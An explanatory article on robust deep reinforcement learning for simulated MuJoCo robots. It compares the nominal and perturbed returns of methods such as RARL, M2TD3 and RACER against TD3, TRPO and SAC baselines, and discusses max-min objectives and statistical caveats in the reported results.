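# Nominal versus perturbed return of robust deep reinforcement learning on continuous-control benchmarks

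## What nominal return, perturbed return and robust training mean

Robust reinforcement learning trains controllers to keep working when conditions change. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the action, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score better. Much of this training takes place in a simulator, and no simulator matches the world exactly. The real robot may weigh more than its model or walk on slicker ground, and a controller that runs well in simulation may then fall over at once. Robust methods include such differences in the training. A controller that has to cope with a heavy torso and a slippery floor may, however, run more slowly when the torso and the floor are ordinary. Researchers can measure any such loss in performance directly with simulated robots. They score a robustly trained controller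 and an ordinarily trained one, each with the physics unaltered and again with the physics altered.

### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy is the rule a controller uses to pick its actions. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) define it as a mapping from states to actions, and the aim of learning as finding the mapping with the highest expected total reward. For a simulated robot, the state is a list of the positions and velocities of its body parts, and the action is a list of joint torques. A neural network computes the action from the state at every step. After each action the simulator gives a reward, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, usually 1,000 steps.

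Theorists write a slightly different sum. For a policy $\pi$ and dynamics $P$ (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the discounted return

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. Training algorithms maximize this discounted sum, while results tables usually report the plain one. The gap can matter a little. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, the paper behind a standard set of perturbed robot tasks called the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, trained with $\gamma = 0.99$. At that setting a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so the policy that is best by the algorithm's measure need not be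 quite the best by the table's.

Nominal return is the average return on the nominal task, which is the simulator with its default masses and friction and no disturbance. Perturbed return is the average return after an experimenter changes something. Standard training is reinforcement learning on the nominal task alone.

### The simulated robots

Nearly all the evidence on how much robust training lowers nominal return comes from simulations in one physics engine, MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). DeepMind acquired it in 2021 and released it as open source in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* documentation. Researchers usually run it through Gymnasium, an open-source library that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, present as a common interface between tasks and learning algorithms. Seven of Gymnasium's eleven MuJoCo tasks recur in robustness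 research, and the Farama Foundation gives their rules in *Inverted Pendulum*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Swimmer*, *Ant* and *Humanoid Standup*.

| Task | Robot and goal | Reward at each step | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole on a cart; keep it upright | 1 | Pole tilts more than 0.2 radians |
| Hopper | Two-dimensional one-legged figure, three motors; hop forward | 1 for staying up, plus forward speed, minus a small charge for effort | Torso drops below 0.7 m or leans more than 0.2 radians |
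| Walker | Two-dimensional two-legged figure, six motors; walk forward | Same as Hopper | Torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or lean exceeds 1 radian |
| HalfCheetah | Two-dimensional runner with a front and a back leg, six motors; run forward | Forward speed minus effort | Nothing |
| Swimmer | Chain of three links in fluid, two motors; swim forward | Forward speed minus effort | Nothing |
| Ant | Three-dimensional four-legged robot, eight motors; run forward | 1 for staying up, plus forward speed, minus effort and hard contacts | Torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m |
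| HumanoidStandup | Humanoid lying on its back, 17 motors; stand up | Torso height divided by the time step, plus 1, minus effort and impacts | Nothing |

These reward rules affect how perturbations reduce return. A Hopper that stands still for the whole episode collects about 1,000. To reach 3,800, the reward threshold in the task's documentation, it must also average roughly 2.8 metres per second. If it falls at step 100, it loses the rewards for staying upright and moving forward on all remaining steps. Returns on Hopper, Walker and Ant can therefore drop suddenly once a perturbation is large enough to topple the robot. A HalfCheetah episode doesn't end when the robot falls, but moving backward earns negative reward, so the return can fall below zero. InvertedPendulum's return is capped at 1,000, so once standard training reaches that cap, a robust policy can at best match it on the nominal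 task.

Returns on HumanoidStandup are on a different scale from those on other tasks, reaching around 100,000, because the reward divides height by a small fraction of a second. A humanoid that never gets off the floor still receives a good deal of that return.

The nominal task has also changed. Through version 4 of the Walker task, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. In version 5, both feet have a coefficient of 1.9. Returns reported in 2017 and 2026 may therefore come from different versions of the robot, so it is safer to compare policies within a single study.

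### The usual training algorithms

Robustness papers compare their methods with a handful of standard algorithms, and often build on them too.

- Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) improves the policy in steps, with a limit on how far each step may move its action probabilities.
- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) pursues the same caution more cheaply, by clipping the incentive for large changes.
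- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) adds a bonus for randomness in the actions, which keeps the policy exploring and, as Zouitine and colleagues note, also lends it some robustness.
- Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3) trains two networks, called critics, to estimate future return, and uses the lower of their two estimates.
- Domain randomization (DR) is a training scheme that works on top of an algorithm such as TD3: it draws new physical parameters at random for each episode.

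TD3 deserves a little more detail, since it is the usual non-robust baseline. Its predecessor trained the policy to maximize a single critic's estimate. As *HypEMBER* (2026) explains, errors in that critic then pass into the policy and often produce systematic overestimates of how good an action is. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, trains both critics towards the target

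$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}\big(s',\, \pi_{\phi'}(s')+\epsilon\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state, $Q_{\theta'_i}$ a slowly updated copy of critic $i$, $\pi_{\phi'}$ a slowly updated copy of the policy, and $\epsilon$ a little clipped noise. The algorithm updates the policy less often than the critics, which is the delay in its name.

### What an experimenter can perturb

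A perturbation may alter the robot's physical parameters, push on it with external forces, interfere with its commands or falsify its observations.

Physical parameters are quantities such as mass and friction. Ant's torso weighs 0.33 kg by default, and the suite of Zouitine and colleagues lets it range from 0.1 kg up to 3.0 kg, which is about nine times the default. External forces act on chosen body parts. On Hopper, the suite applies a force to the foot, with horizontal and vertical components between −3 and 3. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train an adversary to apply forces, and argue that forces can stand in for many modelling errors. Extra friction, for example, acts like a force at the point of contact against the direction of motion.

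When the perturbation targets commands, the robot executes a blend of the policy's action $a$ and an adversarial action $\bar a$, written $\alpha a + (1-\alpha)\bar a$ in the suite's notation. Perturbed observations give the policy wrong readings without changing the robot's body or the ground, so any loss of return comes from actions that suit a state the robot is not in. Schott and colleagues treat robustness to altered inputs separately from robustness to altered dynamics, and there is no reason to expect a method that provides one to provide the other.

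The return a policy can achieve also depends on whether the perturbation stays fixed for a whole episode, like a heavier torso, or changes at every step, like a series of shoves. In a toy problem from Grand-Clément, a controller chooses repeatedly between two actions. One leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and an adversary fixes in advance which is which. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a controller that knows which action is rewarded gets a return of 4.74. A controller that doesn't know, but remembers the outcome of its first choice, gets 4.29, because only that choice is a guess. A controller with neither knowledge nor memory can do no better than choose at random, which gives 2.37. If the adversary can instead swap the outcomes at every step after seeing the action, every policy gets 0. The policy networks in the experiments of Zouitine and colleagues take only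 the current state as input, so they can't use earlier steps of the episode to work out that the torso is heavy.

### Three objectives

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and dynamics $P$ under which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the range of dynamics the policy might face. Writing $P_0$ for the nominal dynamics, one can then ask for three different things:

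$$\text{standard: } \max_\pi R(\pi,P_0) \qquad \text{average: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[R(\pi,P)\big] \qquad \text{max-min: } \max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P)$$

Domain randomization aims to maximize average return over the parameter set, usually with every point equally likely. This average-case return can differ greatly from nominal return because the default parameters often sit near one edge of the range. For example, if Ant's torso mass is drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 3.0 kg, the torso is heavier than the default in 92% of training episodes.

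The max-min objective is to find the policy with the best worst-case return. Grand-Clément describes it as a zero-sum game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the dynamics that minimize its return. The game is very hard to solve in general. Even computing the worst-case return of one policy can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is likely to exist. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that the usual solution is to assume a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the adversary may choose the dynamics in each state independently of the other states. Real bodies violate this assumption because a torso, for example, has the same mass whether the leg is bent or straight. Zouitine and colleagues accordingly describe their parameter sets as non-rectangular, and warn that training against an adversary who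 changes the dynamics at every step may then produce a different policy from the one that solves the max-min problem with fixed dynamics.

Deep learning methods therefore approximate the worst case. Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trains a second network to push the robot. M2TD3, a 2022 extension of TD3, trains against whichever masses and friction currently look worst. Evaluation also approximates the worst case: the suite runs several episodes at each point of a uniform grid over the parameter ranges and takes the lowest average as the worst-case return. The true minimum may lie between grid points, so apart from sampling noise, this figure is equal to or higher than the true minimum.

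### Nominal cost

Let $R_0$ stand for nominal return. The nominal cost of robust training is the share of the standard policy's nominal return that the robust policy gives up:

$$\text{nominal cost}=\frac{R_0(\text{standard})-R_0(\text{robust})}{R_0(\text{standard})}$$

Suppose that standard training yields a fast policy with a nominal return of 5,000 and a worst-case return of 500, and that robust training yields a cautious one with 4,600 and 3,000 (invented numbers). Robust training then lowers the nominal return by 8% and raises the worst-case return by 2,500 points, to six times the standard policy's. Whether that is a good trade depends on the objective and, if the objective is average return, on how often the bad condition occurs. If the nominal and worst conditions are the only two, the scores are as follows.

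| Objective | Fast policy | Cautious policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5,000 | 4,600 | Fast |
| Average, worst condition in 10% of episodes | 4,550 | 4,440 | Fast |
| Average, worst condition in 50% of episodes | 2,750 | 3,800 | Cautious |
| Max-min | 500 | 3,000 | Cautious |

The average objective switches from the fast policy to the cautious one when the bad condition makes up about 14% of episodes.

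Percentages work here because every return is well above zero, but returns on these benchmarks are often negative or near zero. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* reports a return of −76 for TRPO on Ant. A robust policy with a return of 200 would beat that baseline by 276 points, yet the formula would give it a nominal cost of 364%. Dividing by the baseline's absolute value corrects the sign, but a small denominator still turns a trivial difference into a huge percentage. Worst-case returns are especially prone to this: Zouitine and colleagues measured −124 on Ant and −546 on HalfCheetah for standard TD3. HumanoidStandup has the opposite problem, since the reward a robot collects on the floor inflates the denominator and makes real differences look small. When returns are negative or near zero, the difference in points is more reliable than the percentage.

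### Why the cost should never be negative

In theory robust training cannot win on the nominal task. Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy for the nominal dynamics. By definition no policy, however anyone trained it, has a higher return there:

$$R(\pi_{\text{robust}},P_0)\;\le\; R(\pi^*,P_0)$$

Measured against $\pi^*$, the nominal cost is zero or positive (given a positive return). It is zero when one policy maximizes both nominal and worst-case return, as when a pendulum controller holds the pole up for all 1,000 steps under every perturbation in the set. If the uncertainty set contains the nominal dynamics, the cost also has an upper limit, because a policy's nominal return cannot be lower than its worst-case return. The cautious policy has a worst-case return of 3,000, so its nominal cost against an optimum of 5,000 could not have exceeded 40%.

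Experiments, however, compare the robust policy with whatever policy standard training happened to find. The measured difference splits into two parts:

$$R_0(\text{standard})-R_0(\text{robust})=\underbrace{\big[R_0(\pi^*)-R_0(\text{robust})\big]}_{\text{distance of robust policy from optimum}}-\underbrace{\big[R_0(\pi^*)-R_0(\text{standard})\big]}_{\text{shortfall of standard training}}$$

Suppose the optimum is 5,000 but the standard run reaches only 4,400. The cautious policy's nominal return of 4,600 is then 4.5% higher than the standard policy's. The inequality still holds, because 4,600 is below the optimum. If a robust policy truly has the higher nominal return, standard training fell further short of the optimum than the robust policy did.

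Such shortfalls are common in deep reinforcement learning. On the Ant task where TRPO reached −76 after a million steps, PPO reached 1,083 and TD3 4,372, so a robust method with a return of 2,000 would seem to sacrifice no nominal return if compared with PPO, but more than half if compared with TD3. Pinto and colleagues observe that only a small fraction of training runs on Walker lead to stable walking, and report that their adversarially trained policies beat the TRPO baseline even with no adversary present. Chance can also make a robust method look better than its baseline. TD3's returns on Ant had a standard deviation of about 1,000 across ten runs, so their mean has a standard error of about 300, and a robust policy that averages 200 points more has not clearly beaten TD3.

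## Adversarial pushes: the 2017 RARL result and its 2022 re-run

In 2017 Pinto and colleagues reported that RARL improved nominal return. In 2022 another group tested RARL on the same five robots, using a newer learning algorithm, and it fell short of standard training on all five. The results differ partly because the groups trained their baselines differently, and partly because one reported its best run and the other its average.

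### A game between two networks

RARL trains two policy networks in one simulator. The protagonist $\mu$ controls the robot's joints. The adversary $\nu$ applies forces to the robot's body. At every step both networks receive the same state $s_t$, the protagonist outputs an action $a^1_t$, the adversary outputs an action $a^2_t$, and the simulator applies both. The protagonist then receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, so whatever one gains the other loses. The protagonist's problem is

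$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\Big].$$

Solving such a game exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the action spaces. Pinto and colleagues approximate the solution by letting the players take turns:

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run episodes with both players acting, and update the protagonist for a set number of rounds on the rewards it collected.
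3. Freeze the protagonist. Run fresh episodes, and update the adversary for a set number of rounds on the negative of those rewards.
4. Go back to step 2, for 100 iterations on InvertedPendulum and 500 on the other tasks.

Both the protagonist and the adversary learn with TRPO. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist trained against a fixed adversary could overfit to it.

Pinto and colleagues justify the pushes with a risk measure. Let $\rho$ be the policy's return under one of the many dynamics it might meet. Instead of the average of $\rho$, they aim at the conditional value at risk,

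$$\rho_{RC}=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho \,\big|\, \rho\le Q_\alpha(\rho)\big],$$

where $Q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile. With $\alpha=0.1$ this is the average return over the worst tenth of cases. Earlier methods found those cases by sampling many values of mass and friction and keeping the worst runs. In RARL the adversary steers episodes towards bad outcomes, and the maximum force it may use takes the place of $\alpha$.

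A force limit of zero gives standard training. Raising it makes training more pessimistic, since the protagonist learns from worse and worse episodes. Past some point learning becomes unstable, and a strong enough adversary can stop any policy from doing the task. No formula connects the force limit to a percentile, so researchers tune it by hand for each robot. *UACER* (2025) describes a later method of the same family and sets a separate cap on the force in every environment to keep the policy from collapsing.

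### Where the forces act

The experimenter also chooses where the adversary may push. Pinto and colleagues consider this a strength because it lets them aim the adversary at a robot's weak points.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Force components |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 6 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 3 |
| Hopper | Foot | 2 |
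| Walker | Both feet | 4 |

The trained adversaries adapted their pushes to the robot's state. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to stay under the pole and risked running out of track. Pushing the other way would have been less effective because the cart could have slowed down. On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air, and pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction while the foot was on the ground. The reduced friction amounts to a slippery floor, which may be why training against pushes on the foot also helped when friction changed.

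### What the 2017 experiments found

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO, each from a different random start. They chose TRPO's settings by grid search. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the return they report for the best policy of each kind with no adversary present. The last column is calculated from those means.

| Task | TRPO | RARL | Nominal cost |
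|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 | −6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | 1.1% |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 | 0.7% |
| Walker | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 | −8.0% |

RARL thus gained 7–8% on two tasks, lost about 1% on two and tied at the cap on InvertedPendulum.

These numbers come from the best of 50 runs. If returns across runs were normally distributed, the top run would lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a method with erratic runs could have a better best policy but a worse typical one. The averages over all 50 runs suggest that this selection did not favor RARL. Its mean return was higher than TRPO's on all four tasks plotted in the paper (InvertedPendulum was left out as too easy), and on Hopper its return varied much less from run to run. Yet the two methods' best Hopper policies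 had nearly the same return. RARL seems to have made good runs more common on Hopper without improving the best one, which would help someone who trains once but not someone who trains 50 times and keeps the best policy.

Comparing only the best runs helps measure the loss of nominal return because it excludes most of the training failures that lower an average. The wins on HalfCheetah and Walker remain in this comparison, but they are based on one policy per method. The ± figures measure how much that policy's return varies, not how much the maximum would change if another 50 policies were trained. That change could well be larger than a 7% gap.

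The percentile plots in "Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" sort the policies for each task by final return and compare the two methods at every rank. RARL had clear advantages on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. The paper then repeats the comparison after freezing each policy and training a new adversary against it. RARL's policies did better under these attacks too, as one would expect, since they had trained against adversaries of the same kind.

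Changed physics is a harder test because RARL never varied mass or friction in training. The default masses were 4.89 for the pendulum, 6.36 for HalfCheetah's torso and 3.53 for the torsos of Hopper and Walker. When these masses were changed, RARL's policies kept significantly more of their return than TRPO's. The same was true when friction was changed on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, where TRPO's return fell sharply. When mass and friction were changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL scored higher at most combinations. Taken at face value, the 2017 results show that RARL performed better than TRPO under perturbation, while its nominal return ranged from 1% lower to 8% higher.

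### The 2022 re-run

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, introduced M2TD3 and tested it mainly on changed masses and friction. In an appendix they turned to pushes, using the tasks from the code that Pinto and colleagues had published. They compared seven methods:

- plain TD3;
- domain randomization (DR), which in this setting presumably means random pushes;
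- M2TD3, which updates the policy and the adversary at the same time;
- the same method built on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3;
- M3DDPG, a DDPG-based method whose critic assumes the worst possible opponent at every future step;
- RARL built on TD3;
- RARL built on TRPO, as in the original.

The researchers trained each method five times, for two million steps per run. To measure performance under attack, they froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it for another two million steps. They did this three times per policy, recorded the return every 100,000 steps, and kept the lowest of the 60 readings. Taking the minimum of so many noisy readings lowers the result somewhat, especially for policies whose returns fluctuate.

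The returns with no force were as follows.

| Task | TD3 | DR | M2TD3 | M3DDPG | RARL on TD3 | RARL on TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,300 ± 900 | 12,100 ± 300 | 11,500 ± 900 | 12,100 ± 300 | 10,400 ± 900 | 6,800 ± 2,700 |
| Hopper | 3,480 ± 160 | 3,550 ± 140 | 3,250 ± 560 | 1,660 ± 330 | 2,420 ± 940 | 290 ± 70 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 630 ± 460 | 100 ± 70 |
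| Swimmer | 142 ± 9 | 122 ± 25 | 138 ± 9 | 151 ± 6 | 121 ± 5 | 21 ± 10 |
| Walker | 4,180 ± 440 | 4,270 ± 610 | 4,590 ± 1,050 | 2,260 ± 500 | 3,950 ± 270 | 320 ± 80 |

Under the newly trained adversaries they fell to these levels.

| Task | TD3 | DR | M2TD3 | M3DDPG | RARL on TD3 | RARL on TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,200 ± 1,100 | 11,200 ± 500 | 10,700 ± 900 | 11,300 ± 200 | 10,000 ± 1,000 | 3,300 ± 3,200 |
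| Hopper | 500 ± 130 | 1,790 ± 1,250 | 2,640 ± 840 | 690 ± 230 | 820 ± 450 | 260 ± 80 |
| InvertedPendulum | 30 ± 10 | 230 ± 390 | 830 ± 350 | 800 ± 380 | 40 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 |
| Swimmer | 96 ± 15 | 60 ± 48 | 114 ± 8 | 121 ± 4 | 80 ± 5 | −71 ± 37 |
| Walker | 3,740 ± 590 | 3,610 ± 930 | 4,260 ± 1,040 | 1,630 ± 320 | 3,110 ± 130 | 140 ± 80 |

Measured against TD3, the no-force returns imply these nominal costs.

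| Task | DR | M2TD3 | M3DDPG | RARL on TD3 | RARL on TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −7% | −2% | −7% | 8% | 40% |
| Hopper | −2% | 7% | 52% | 30% | 92% |
| InvertedPendulum | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 90% |
| Swimmer | 14% | 3% | −6% | 15% | 85% |
| Walker | −2% | −10% | 46% | 6% | 92% |

### Which differences are real

Many of these percentages are noise. On Hopper, for example, M2TD3 scores 230 points below TD3. Combining the two reported errors gives $\sqrt{160^2+560^2}\approx 580$, so the gap is 0.4 standard errors.

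Tanabe and colleagues label the ± figures as standard errors, but some of the InvertedPendulum figures are too large for that. Five returns between 0 and 1,000 have a standard error of at most about 245, and the tables contain ±460, ±390 and ±380. The figures are probably standard deviations. If so, the true standard errors are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, and every gap in return spans 2.2 times as many standard errors as the labels imply.

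Some conclusions hold whether or not the figures are labelled correctly. DR and M2TD3 stay within two standard errors of TD3 on all five tasks, so there is no evidence that either method lowered or raised nominal return. M3DDPG's return is clearly lower than TD3's on Hopper and Walker, by 5.0 and 2.9 standard errors if the labels are right and by more if they are wrong. Its apparent gains on HalfCheetah and Swimmer fall just short of two standard errors even if the labels are wrong.

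The strength of the evidence against RARL on TD3 depends on whether the reported spreads are standard errors, as labelled, or standard deviations. If they are standard errors, only RARL's loss on Swimmer reaches two standard errors, which is borderline with five runs. If they are standard deviations, the losses on Hopper (2.5 standard errors) and Swimmer (4.6) are both fairly solid, while those on HalfCheetah, InvertedPendulum and Walker remain uncertain. RARL scored below TD3 on all five tasks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if RARL made no difference.

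M3DDPG's losses may not come entirely from pessimism, because it uses DDPG and the baseline uses TD3. M2TD3's return fell from 3,250 to 2,630 on Hopper, and from 4,590 to 2,810 on Walker, when the researchers built it on DDPG. The comparison has no plain DDPG baseline, so we can't tell how much of M3DDPG's 52% and 46% losses comes from the weaker algorithm.

The gains under attack are clearer. TD3 lost 86% of its Hopper return and 97% of its InvertedPendulum return to the new adversaries. Under the same attacks, M2TD3 scored 2,640 on Hopper, over five times TD3's 500, and 830 on InvertedPendulum, compared with TD3's 30. RARL on TD3 helped much less. On Hopper, its return was 1,060 points lower than TD3's without force and 320 points higher under attack. On HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker, its mean return was below TD3's in both conditions. HalfCheetah and Walker were poor tests of robustness,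 since the pushes reduced plain TD3's return by only about 10%.

### Why taking turns can fail

Tanabe and colleagues blame RARL's alternating updates, and show the problem with a function of two numbers:

$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+\alpha xy.$$

Let the protagonist choose $x$ to make $f$ large and the adversary choose $y$ to make it small. The game has an obvious solution at $x=y=0$: from there neither player can do better by moving alone. Now let them take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

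$$x\leftarrow \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,y,\qquad y\leftarrow -\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,x.$$

Each full round multiplies $y$ by $-\tfrac{\alpha^2}{4}$. The players spiral in to the solution if $\alpha$ is below 2 and spiral outwards if it is above 2, even though each reply is the best possible. With $\alpha=3$ and a start at $y=1$, the moves are $x=1.5$, $y=-2.25$, $x=-3.4$, $y=5.1$, and so on.

Limiting $y$, as RARL limits its adversary's forces, keeps the values in this example from growing without bound, but the players still don't converge. If $y$ must stay between −1 and 1 and $\alpha=3$, they cycle through $y=1$, $x=1.5$, $y=-1$ and $x=-1.5$, then return to $y=1$. This resembles a robot that learns to brace against a push from the left, then unlearns that to brace against a push from the right.

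The loop lowers the protagonist's return even without an adversary's push. If $y=0$ means "no force", the protagonist's nominal return is $f(x,0)=-x^2$. At the solution, $x=0$, the nominal return is 0, the highest possible, and the worst case is also 0. A protagonist caught in the loop at $x=1.5$ has a nominal return of −2.25 and a worst case of −5.75. In this game, robustness requires no loss of nominal return, so the whole nominal loss comes from the way the players train. RARL's losses on Hopper and Swimmer could have the same cause.

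Changing both numbers a little at the same time avoids the problem. With $\alpha=3$, simultaneous gradient steps converge to zero as long as the step size is below about 0.31. M2TD3 takes steps of this kind. RARL also limits each player's turn to a set number of updates, so the players don't jump straight to a best reply. Tanabe and colleagues concede that stopping early softens the problem, but they see a second one. The critic of RARL's protagonist doesn't receive the adversary's action as an input, as M2TD3's critic does, so its estimates go out of date each time the adversary changes.

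Instability also shows up in the simplest real control problems. In a linear-quadratic system, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and the penalty is a quadratic function of them. Engineers can compute good controllers for such systems exactly. Yet according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a 2020 analysis by Zhang, Hu and Başar found that RARL can be unstable and have trouble converging even there. Suppose the controller and the current adversary together multiply the state by 0.9 at each step, and a single adversary update raises that factor to 1.1. After 100 steps the state is nearly 14,000 times its starting size, and the episode contains very little from which the controller could learn.

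The example shows that RARL can fail under ordinary conditions, but it doesn't prove that RARL must fail on a walking robot. Hopper's reward is nothing like $y^2-x^2+\alpha xy$, and whether the real game is stable depends on the forces, the step sizes and the number of updates per turn.

### How far the re-run undercuts the original

The re-run's TRPO scores are weak evidence against the 2017 result, even though both used the same algorithm, because they are too low to show how much robust training reduces nominal return. The TRPO version scored 290 on Hopper and 320 on Walker, where Pinto and colleagues reported 3,590 and 5,854. It averaged 100 on InvertedPendulum, the easiest of the five tasks, where both TRPO and RARL reached the maximum of 1,000 in 2017. Robust training alone can hardly explain that gap. The re-run also had no plain TRPO baseline, so the 40–92% in the table mixes the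 effect of RARL with the effect of swapping TD3 for TRPO.

The re-run's low scores may have several causes. Tanabe and colleagues, commenting on similarly low scores in their mass and friction experiments, suggest that the alternating updates and TRPO's need for more data may be responsible. TRPO learns only from fresh episodes, while TD3 reuses old ones. Pinto and colleagues also searched for good TRPO settings and used networks with 64 units per layer, while the re-run gave every method's protagonist the settings from the mass and friction experiments, with 256 units per layer. In addition, the 2017 table shows the best of 50 policies, while the 2022 table shows the average of five. The exception is HalfCheetah, where the re-run's TRPO version averaged 6,800, above the best policy of 2017, though with a spread of 2,700.

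RARL on TD3 is a fairer test because its baseline uses the same learning algorithm. Its average of 630 with a spread of 460 on InvertedPendulum is roughly what three perfect runs and two near-total failures would produce. Hopper's 2,420 ± 940 also suggests a mixture of good and bad runs. So the drop in nominal return in the re-run may come largely from failed runs, with the successful runs losing little. That would fit the 2017 table, which shows only the most successful run, but it contradicts the other 2017 finding, that RARL makes training more reliable.

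The 2017 gains also look smaller beside a stronger baseline. On HalfCheetah, RARL's best policy beat TRPO's by 351 points, but plain TD3 averaged 11,300 in the re-run, more than twice either score. If the task is the same in both studies, both 2017 policies were far from the best achievable. On Swimmer, however, TRPO's 2017 score of 358 is more than double any score in the re-run. The 2017 Walker score of 5,854 is also higher than TD3's 4,180 in the re-run, though this compares a best run with an average.

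*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) reports another failure to reproduce the benefit and points to a different cause. It compares PPO policies trained against one adversary with policies trained against three or five. A single adversary sometimes had a negligible effect on return in the validation tests or slightly lowered it, while a population of three or five did better than a single one in every environment. The paper attributes the conflict with RARL to the care Pinto and colleagues took in choosing where the forces act. If that is right, some of RARL's success came from its designers' knowledge of the robots and would not transfer to a robot whose weak points are unknown. This explanation can't account for the 2022 results, because that study used the original tasks.

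On balance, the evidence supports only a modest reading of the 2017 paper, in which RARL can produce policies that do at least as well as TRPO's when no force is applied. The best RARL policies did so, but the claim that RARL does this reliably, or against a strong baseline, has not held up.

### What the 2026 successors report

Researchers still build on RARL, mostly by restraining the adversary. Wu and colleagues call their version RACER. They argue that an unrestrained adversary keeps knocking the robot into positions from which it can't recover, so that it spends much of its training on the floor and sees few examples of good running. RACER therefore changes the adversary's reward from $-r$ to

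$$r_a=-\big(r_p+R(s)\big),$$

where $r_p$ is the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ grows when the robot is in danger, for example when Walker's torso drops below a height of 1.2. The adversary now loses reward for keeping the robot in trouble, and learns to push when the robot is stable. A second change concerns the algorithm underneath, SAC, which like TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Under attack the estimates drift apart, and the lower one becomes far too pessimistic. RACER adds a penalty for disagreement between them.

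Wu and colleagues tested it on four tasks from another MuJoCo collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, with episodes of 500 steps and five runs per method. They report returns against a newly trained adversary, next to the return of plain SAC without an attack, but give no table of nominal returns for the robust methods.

| Task | SAC, no attack | RARL, attacked | RACER, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
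| Walker-Run | 261 ± 56 | 258 ± 50 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 119 ± 160 | 153 ± 112 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 275 ± 62 | 268 ± 52 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

These results give a rough bound on how much nominal return robust training loses. An adversary can choose to apply no force, so if it has trained properly, a policy's nominal return should be at least as high as its return under attack. RACER's nominal return on Walker-Run should then be at least 300, 15% above SAC's, and RARL's should be no more than about 3% below SAC's on any of the four tasks. But the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, and they are large. RACER's lead on Walker-Run is 1.2 standard errors. The difference between RARL and SAC on the same task has a standard error of about 34 points, or 13% of SAC's return, so a considerable loss of nominal return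 could go undetected.

The forces in these tests may also be weak. The adversary's maximum force is 1.0 on Walker, Hopper and Cheetah and 0.005 on Cartpole, and Wu and colleagues set the limits low in sensitive environments to prevent collapse. RACER also had the highest average return over a range of changed masses, friction and damping with no adversary present, but that average is not nominal return either.

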